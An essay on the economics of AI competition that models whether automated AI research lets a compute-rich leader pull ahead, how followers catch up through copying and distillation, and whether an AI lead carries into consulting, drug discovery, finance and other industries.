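*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading developer and an unrestrained rival, therefore separates the calendar lag from the catch-up time. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the leader's software doubles every month, a follower six months behind has six doublings to make up. It could catch up in six months by copying the leader. If the leader cut off the copying and the follower needed three months for each doubling, catching up would take 18 months.

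Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag behind the frontier is a gap of about eight points, compared with about four at half the pace.

A large gap in software may still make little difference to what the models can do. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of a model's remaining errors, and that a leader with ten times its rival's compute makes 20 errors on a test where the rival makes 30. If both increase their compute a thousandfold, the leader makes about six errors and the rival about nine. The leader still has ten times as much compute, but its advantage has shrunk from ten errors to three. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson,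 2025) argues that diminishing returns of this kind will make models converge even if a few companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

Their argument works best for measures with a ceiling, such as the share of questions a model gets right, and is weaker for a developer that uses extra compute to do more work. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), finds that running a model for longer on one task also brings diminishing returns, but treats using the compute for more tasks as a separate case. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can serve roughly ten times as many customers, or run ten times as many AI researchers, even if each copy of its model is barely better than the rival's.

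### Estimating r from the years when people did the research

No developer has fully automated its research, so economists have to estimate r from periods when people did the work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for several kinds of software. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish and gave an r of 0.825. For the other software, the 90% intervals were too wide to narrow r down much. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, ran from 0.46 to 3.67.

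Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared estimates of how fast software had improved in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each, which stood in for the number of researchers. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extended well below 1.

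The leader in the two-developer example would pull away without limit at any of those central values. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if nothing else slowed it down. Their calculation uses the average λ and β across the three fields, 1.40 and 1.01. A λ above 1 is strange because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and most models of this kind rule it out. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years.

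Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort. Language models depend on ideas from computer vision, for instance, and a count of language papers misses the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They put the share of research spending that went on compute at about two-thirds. With the growth rates in natural logarithms, their figures give

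r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate could be too low, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. It could also be too high. Erdil and his co-authors found that this method, which divides one growth rate by another, probably overstated the returns in computer chess by a lot. Compute was also growing throughout the period, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from extra chips.

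The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), splits r into returns on capability and returns on efficiency. Tadepalli objects that ordinary models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one, as if some number of first-year students could replace the lead researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

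Tadepalli estimates a return on capability of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The return on efficiency, based on published estimates of algorithmic progress, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. If efficiency is the bottleneck, a developer with twice the compute would end up with software 1.8 times as good if the return is 0.45, and its lead would grow without limit if the return is 1.07.

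### Do experiments need ever more compute?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments use. A million AI researchers with enough chips for a thousand experiments would choose those experiments carefully, but most of the researchers would then have to wait for results. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

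*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, which indicates that the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

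Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the largest models. Computation was getting cheaper, but frontier models were growing so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to compute. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

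The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same year, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments.

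Other evidence is divided too. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. But Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that better research may let them extrapolate more.

Software progress could also speed up a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses a formula in which labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast.

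The leader keeps an advantage even when experiments are scarce, because it can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Scarcity does make runaway progress less likely, which is often taken as good news for smaller developers. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. AI can then multiply only the labour, which divides r by three. Their central estimates of r fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

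The two-developer example gives a less comforting result for the follower. If one developer has twice the chips for both uses, and r is the estimate before the cut, the software ratio settles at

2^(r/(1 − r/3)).

That is 4 when r is 1.2 and about 36 when r is 1.9. Without copying, a developer with twice the compute could therefore build a very large lead even if the industry's progress never becomes explosive.

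### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. They break the software feedback loop into three steps and multiply the strengths of those steps. If the product is above 1, each round of progress leads to a larger one.

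- More research effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and they assume that research effort tripled too, so the strength of this step is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- Better algorithms make models more capable. Across many models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a rise of 6.5 points on the Epoch index, and they assume that better algorithms work like extra compute.
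- More capable models add to research effort. This step has no good direct measurement, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The required strength is 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

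4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true average lower still. They also think that the gain from each point has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the average.

The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold figure is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and Anthropic is already past it. At 1.5-fold, it rises to about 42%. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort without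 a matching gain in algorithms would raise the threshold.

A compute lead can grow even if r falls short of the threshold. With r at 0.8, acceleration fades, but the leader's software still ends up 16 times as good if nobody copies it.

### How developers with less compute keep up

Trailing developers have copied a great deal so far. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay examines whether a developer can overcome a tenfold disadvantage by using its chips better.

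A developer with less compute could overtake the leaders only by inventing better algorithms than they do. Scarcity may encourage bold ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several influential ones. But leading developers can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Even after adjusting for living costs, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. Some inventions also help large models more than small ones, so they are worth more to a company with more chips.

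Imitation is faster than invention, partly because it is easier to look for something once a rival has shown that it exists. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some with much less training compute. But even a follower that understood a new model immediately might need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu, two followers, still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated most of their research costs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

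Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, probably does the most to help developers that are behind catch up. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about four billion tokens of its answers, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. However, the model being trained has to be large enough to learn from the answers. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do a lot of trial-and-error training itself.

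Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several times over but doesn't remove it. Measured lags fit that guess fairly well. Using the slope from Cunningham and colleagues, ten times the compute is worth

6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points

on the Epoch index, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. The real lags are shorter. Most of the measurements below come from Epoch AI, including two on its page *Open-weight models*. The last comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported.

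| Models and test | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index, earlier measurement | 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking and cyber defence, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
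| Chinese models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |

One would expect a developer with about 3.4 times less compute to trail by eight points. If it actually has ten times less, copying and efficiency have made up for roughly a factor of three.

These lags are probably underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lags are also measured from the day the leader releases a model, although its own researchers may have been using it for some time. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) put the real Chinese lag at about eight months and judged that long enough to make a product uncompetitive. By August, however, *Are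 Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the best open-weight models could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

The measurements also differ on the trend. The Epoch figures for open-weight models suggest a slightly longer lag than before, and the British figures suggest a shorter one. Neither shows followers suddenly falling further behind in 2026, when agents took over much of the routine research at the leading companies. But three or four months of lag is too coarse a measure to detect a small effect. Epoch AI thinks automated research could widen the gap in the next few years even if the compute ratio stays the same.

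Compute alone doesn't guarantee a place at the front either, and in the second quarter of 2026 good management and good research evidently still mattered. Second Thoughts counted five companies that quarter that could afford frontier models, and judged that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, were getting poor results for their money. xAI couldn't make good use of one of its giant data centres, so it was handing the site to Anthropic. Google has since come closer to the top.

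### A follower could use the leader's researchers

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote three of the studies above, has questioned whether self-improvement favours the leader at all. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

In the two-developer example, this would bring the follower's software up to the leader's level with every release. The leader would still have more chips, and with λ at 0.5 it would improve 1.4 times as fast as the follower. But its earlier gains would no longer compound, and it would have to rebuild its software lead after each release.

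The objection depends on the follower being able to use the leader's best model. A leader could ban rivals from using its models for AI research, but Whitfill doubts that it could enforce the ban. The leader could more easily keep its best research models to itself and sell weaker ones, or limit how much work outsiders can buy. Anthropic did something similar in the spring of 2026, when outsiders could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, according to Second Thoughts. Holding a model back costs revenue, and it fails if someone steals the weights. But if self-improvement is fast, even a few months of exclusive use could be valuable, and Ord expects it to widen the gap with a rival a few months behind.

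Google's engineers relied on Claude for programming, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch to Google's own tools. A direct competitor could therefore buy at least some of the leader's advantage in research.

Burtsev's model shows what could happen if such sharing continues. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at its only rival. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they could, because 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above 1. The industry would speed up, but neither company would necessarily pull ahead, so rapid progress alone would not be evidence of a growing lead.

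### Data that would settle the question

Better data on algorithmic progress would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Acceleration was sustained in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024, so developers could considerably narrow the range of plausible rates by publishing how much compute each model took to train.

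Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research effort is growing. To measure that, developers would have to break down their research spending into staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these, which is changing fastest. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report this breakdown.

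A company could test whether compute is the bottleneck by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute, then comparing what they discover. This would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as the cheapest substitute, a survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but few organisations outside the frontier developers have enough chips to do this.

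Even with an exact value of r, we would not know how fast discoveries spread. An evaluator with access to unreleased models could track the leader's lead over its closest rivals on private tests, in both months and points, along with each developer's compute. If the lead in months kept growing while the compute ratio held steady, automated research would be a likely cause. If the lead stayed constant in months but grew in points, followers would be copying as quickly as before, but the leader would be improving faster.

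## Does a lead in AI carry over to other industries?

A developer can be far ahead in AI and still own little outside it. To gain in other industries, it could charge businesses a high price for its model, or sell finished products that compete with those businesses' own. It could also keep its best model to itself and use it to trade, discover drugs or write software, or buy companies that have the customers and permits it lacks.

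### When each route pays

Whether an AI developer should sell its models or products built on them depends on the size of its lead, according to Big Technology's newsletter essay *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. One or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup. Developers that are roughly tied should sell the best products they can build on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is how the essay describes OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to withhold its newest model and use it to build products that rivals with older models can't match.

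In the earlier pricing example, the leader earned only $4 on a $50 job because a rival's work was nearly as good, so the leader would give up little by not selling. If the rival's work were worth only $10, the leader would earn $40 per sale, and few businesses it could run itself would earn more than that.

The same limit applies to finished products, though. A rival with a slightly weaker model can offer a slightly weaker product, so customers will pay extra only for the difference. Using a model in-house is much more profitable where the company that is slightly better or earlier gets the entire reward.

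In trading, an AI developer can earn more by restricting access to its model than by renting it to many funds. Suppose a model can spot a mispriced bond, and the trade is worth $10 million to a fund that makes it alone. If ten funds rent the model, they bid against one another until most of the profit is gone, so none of them will pay much for the model. A developer that trades for itself keeps most of the $10 million until a rival's model can spot the same mispricing. It could also rent the model to a single fund and take a large share of the profit without learning to trade.

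A lead in AI could carry over to drug discovery. Six months could be enough for a developer to find a molecule first and patent it. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so the developer would still hold the rights to the drug long after its rivals had caught up in AI.

The leading AI developer can buy companies in other industries, but its profit is limited because those companies can rent AI without being bought. Suppose an insurer is worth $1 billion today, but would be worth $1.3 billion using the second-best model and $1.4 billion using the developer's. Its owners have no reason to sell for less than $1.3 billion, so the developer gains at most $100 million. A purchase makes more sense when it brings in skilled staff or customers that the developer would need years to find.

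A developer that withheld its best model would probably lose much of its income from renting models. Big Technology calls the scenario unlikely and reports that Sam Altman rejected it in an interview, saying he wanted to put the best AI "in everyone's hands".

Anthropic's recent pricing fits a market of close rivals better than one with a single company far ahead. When it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it cut the price from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

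### AI that improves mainly at building AI

These routes all assume that a model good at AI research is also good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. The software feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate without the models becoming much more useful to a hospital or a shipping company.

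Their model gives a condition for the acceleration to spread. Let S be the total strength of the feedback that speeds up algorithmic progress, where a value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Let h be the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to better algorithms, for each 1% that the algorithms improve. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

S + h > 1.

Suppose S is 1.2 and h is −0.3, so that better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work. S + h is then 0.9. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they are improving about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are improving about 0.6 times as fast.

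Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. An AI system can practise tasks such as programming, games and mathematics in a closed loop, because a computer can check each answer within seconds. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Nobody can check a hiring decision or a business strategy so quickly, and a lack of data may slow progress there. Research agents might also keep raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

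The paper describes its clean division between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work as a strong simplification. A narrow system might discover an algorithm that lets models learn on the job from a few examples, which would quickly make them useful almost everywhere. Work in some valuable industries, above all software, is also easy to check. A narrow acceleration could therefore give a developer a commanding position in software and parts of computational chemistry, but much less of an advantage in construction or care.

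### A large lead in AI can be a small lead elsewhere

Even a model with broad capabilities has to fit into projects that people and machines carry out together. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 60 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes six days and the rest still takes 40, so the whole project runs

100 / (40 + 6) ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

Even if AI did its part instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 2.5 times. The same law limits a leader's advantage over its competitors. If the leader's AI works 20 times as fast as people and a follower's works ten times as fast, the leader completes the whole process much less than twice as fast as the follower.

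| Share of the work that AI can do | Follower's speed-up | Leader's speed-up | Leader's advantage on the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 16.8 | 83% |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 100% |

While people still do 40% of the work, a twofold lead in AI speed is worth 7% to a customer. Nearly all of the lead carries over once AI can do nearly all of the work. An industry could therefore look safe from the leading developer for years and then suddenly become exposed as AI takes over the last human tasks.

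For a business outside AI, the range of tasks a model can handle often matters more than its speed at any one of them, so the leader gains more by doing tasks its rival can't do at all. If the leader's AI covers 70% of the work and the follower's covers 60%, both at ten times human speed, the leader finishes projects 24% faster.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this kind of bottleneck in software, where AI has advanced furthest. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

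The earliest tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (batches of changes that programmers save) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the people who still have to review code and launch products. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two very poor substitutes. For a sense of how tight that limit is, suppose both matter equally at first and AI multiplies the work arriving at one stage by x. If human effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of

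(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

This is 1.21 when x is 2, and it never exceeds 1.26, however much code arrives.

Users are another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces, sharply in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. It is unclear from the data whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. For a developer that wants to enter the software business, being able to produce code easily is not much of an advantage if its rivals can too. Reviewers, reputation and existing users remain scarce, and established software companies have more of them.

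The results have limits. Programmers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimates depend on good matching, though the researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be making a larger difference. And the paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic's Fable models.

Faster coding can also leave mistakes that someone else has to find. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, describes a physicist who supervised an agent and found an invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. Someone without training in physics might well have released the program.

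The wider economy shows even less change so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

### Whole projects instead of single steps

A test of complete projects gives a more favourable picture of how far AI skill transfers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had done for pay. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026.

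An invented example shows why that rise matters commercially. Suppose a client has 100 projects, a freelancer charges $500 for each, and checking an AI's attempt costs $50. The client tries AI first and hires freelancers for the failures. Before paying for the AI itself, the client spends

100 × $50 + 97.5 × $500 = $53,750

at a success rate of 2.5%, which is more than the $50,000 that freelancers alone would cost. At 41.3%, the same sum comes to $34,350, a saving of 31%.

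The index also shows how a lead can matter outside AI research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% in the same comparison, which would save the client $5,400, compared with $15,650 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 succeeds about twice as often but saves the client nearly three times as much, because checking costs the same for both models.

Anthropic's lead was much less clear on other kinds of work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2 on one of two measures of office work. A large lead on one index can also be brief. Fable 5.2 scored more than double its immediate predecessor's 17.9%, so a rival could plausibly make a similar jump with its next release.

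Freelance projects are also easier for AI to take over than most jobs. They come with instructions, are done entirely on a computer and end when the client accepts the result. They don't require a medical licence or a long relationship with a customer.

### Large adopters and small ones

A developer's gains also depend on whether AI leaves its customers' industries with a few giant companies or thousands of small ones. Giant customers could bargain hard over prices or build their own tools. Small ones would have less bargaining power and would be easier for the developer to compete with.

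Evidence from the 2010s suggested that AI favours large firms. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) find that this link has since faded. They measure adoption by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and compare it with sales among publicly listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI adoption grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

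In one model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take customers from smaller ones. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. Suppose one firm sells $50 million a year, ten small firms sell $5 million each, and AI raises an adopter's sales by 20%. The large firm's share rises from 50% to about 55% when it alone has adopted AI, then returns to 50% once all the small firms have adopted it too.

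In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The researchers estimate that about 18% of American firms use it now, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. Concentration still rises and then falls when firms can combine AI with their own data, which might have given large firms a permanent advantage.

Market power may not fall when concentration does. Industries that adopted AI faster also raised their markups faster in both periods. In the later period, markups rose about 4% more for each standard deviation increase in the speed of adoption. In the model, as AI gets cheaper, adopters' costs fall more than their prices do, so average markups keep rising even as small firms catch up.

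The turning point is uncertain, because 18% is barely past 15% and the draft's estimates may change. Job advertisements are also a rough measure, since a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring an AI specialist. Other research is mixed. Firooz and colleagues cite a study that links AI adoption in China to rising concentration. They also cite a finding that cheaper computing favoured large firms with plenty of data, while better methods for processing raw data helped smaller ones.

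For questions about developers, this model's most important limit is its assumption that many AI producers compete, newcomers can enter, and all of them sell to other industries instead of joining them. It describes what happens if the first route stays open to everyone, and can't show whether a leading developer would close it.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers moved into consulting faster than into any other industry outside software. On 4 May, Anthropic announced a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). The venture's engineers fit Claude into the operations of mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. In one example, they would work with doctors to build tools for medical coding and insurance approvals.

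A week later, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. The new company agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, and that acquisition would bring the Deployment Company's engineering staff into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

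Anthropic's venture, now called Ode, has $1.5 billion in backing and bought its second consultancy in August. *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) does not give the price. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported plans for another venture with hubs in London and Berlin.

*Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's joint venture as direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. But McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's venture, and Anthropic still relies on Accenture, Deloitte and PwC to serve the largest companies. The sums are also modest for the AI business. Ode's $1.5 billion is just over a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter.

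AI developers already compete in software with companies that buy their models. Big Technology points to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and to OpenAI's plan to make ChatGPT a single app for many kinds of work, including programming.

Anthropic has entered the health industry in several ways. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and says Anthropic has started its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic has also bought a biotech start-up for $400 million in stock, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026). Paying in stock lets a highly valued developer buy companies without spending cash that it needs for chips.

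In finance, AI developers so far appear to be selling to existing firms more than competing with them. In August, Anthropic and the hedge fund Millennium were jointly developing an AI risk analyst to inform the fund's human risk managers (金融界, *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI*, 2026). A second hedge fund, ExodusPoint, partnered with Anthropic in September (Hedgeweek, *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*). A developer that planned to trade against hedge funds would have less reason to supply them with AI, but these partnerships don't rule out secret trading.

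These moves show that developers want a larger role in other industries, but it's too early to tell whether a lead in AI wins them market share there. The ventures are months old, and none of the announcements includes profit figures.

### Laboratories, permits, data and trust

Biology is a clear example of a field where a better AI model can't replace physical experiments, and cells take as long to grow for the leading developer as for anyone else. Anthropic has built a laboratory near San Francisco for such experiments, which a spokesperson said was not specifically for drug discovery. The company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said that physical experiments would remain the final test in biology for some time (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), which carries a Reuters report).

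Regulators then require trials in people. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing and approval take eight. AI that makes discovery ten times as fast shortens the total from 12 years to 8.4, or by 30%. AI can also speed up the paperwork. In *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that document review became about nine times as fast. But if that review took up 5% of a programme's time, the programme would finish only about 4.5% sooner.

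Anthropic's managers plan to stop short of clinical trials to avoid competing directly with drug companies, according to BriefTea's *Your next medicine could come from AI*, a brief summary of the same Reuters report. If so, established companies will keep the trials, the factories and the sales force, and can bargain for a large share of any drug's profits. They will have less bargaining power if Anthropic owns the patent and several of them want it.

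Safety rules could help an AI developer carry its lead into other industries. Fable 5.2 passes many biology questions to less capable models, to make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon. Life scientists can apply for fuller access, but a drug company that is waiting for approval, or doesn't get it, could be working with a weaker model than the developer's own scientists, even though the restriction wasn't commercially motivated.

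In some industries, data are harder to obtain than permits. An insurer's records of past claims or a bank's records of bad loans aren't on the internet, and a general model contains little information about them. The consulting ventures give developers access to such data. OpenAI announced that its engineers will connect models to customers' data and business processes, and that the company will "generalize the most effective solution patterns" across its clients. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected AI to move local knowledge to a firm's own headquarters, but these ventures could move some of it to the firm's AI supplier.

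Customers have a reason to be careful about what they share with AI developers. A hedge fund that explains how it measures risk is teaching a company that could one day trade against it. Customers also worry about what a developer stores. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and it is building a version of this monitoring that runs on the customer's own systems. Haranas (2026) reported in *How Solution Providers Are ‘Exploring’ OpenAI And Anthropic Partnerships* that IT resellers were still working out in September how closely to tie themselves to the two companies.

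Customers' distrust restrains an AI developer only if they can switch to another one. When several similar models are on sale, a bank can stop buying from a developer that starts lending money, and the developer loses revenue it needs for chips. If one model were far better than the rest, the bank might have to keep buying from its new competitor.

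## Will developers merge or pool their compute?

Customers can bargain with an AI developer by threatening to switch only while several developers compete. A merger between two developers would immediately leave customers with fewer to choose from. But a developer that wants a rival's chips doesn't have to buy the rival. It can rent the chips, share the cost of building new ones, or benefit if a government reassigns them. The effect of a merger or any of these alternatives depends on who has the chips now.

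### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
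| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

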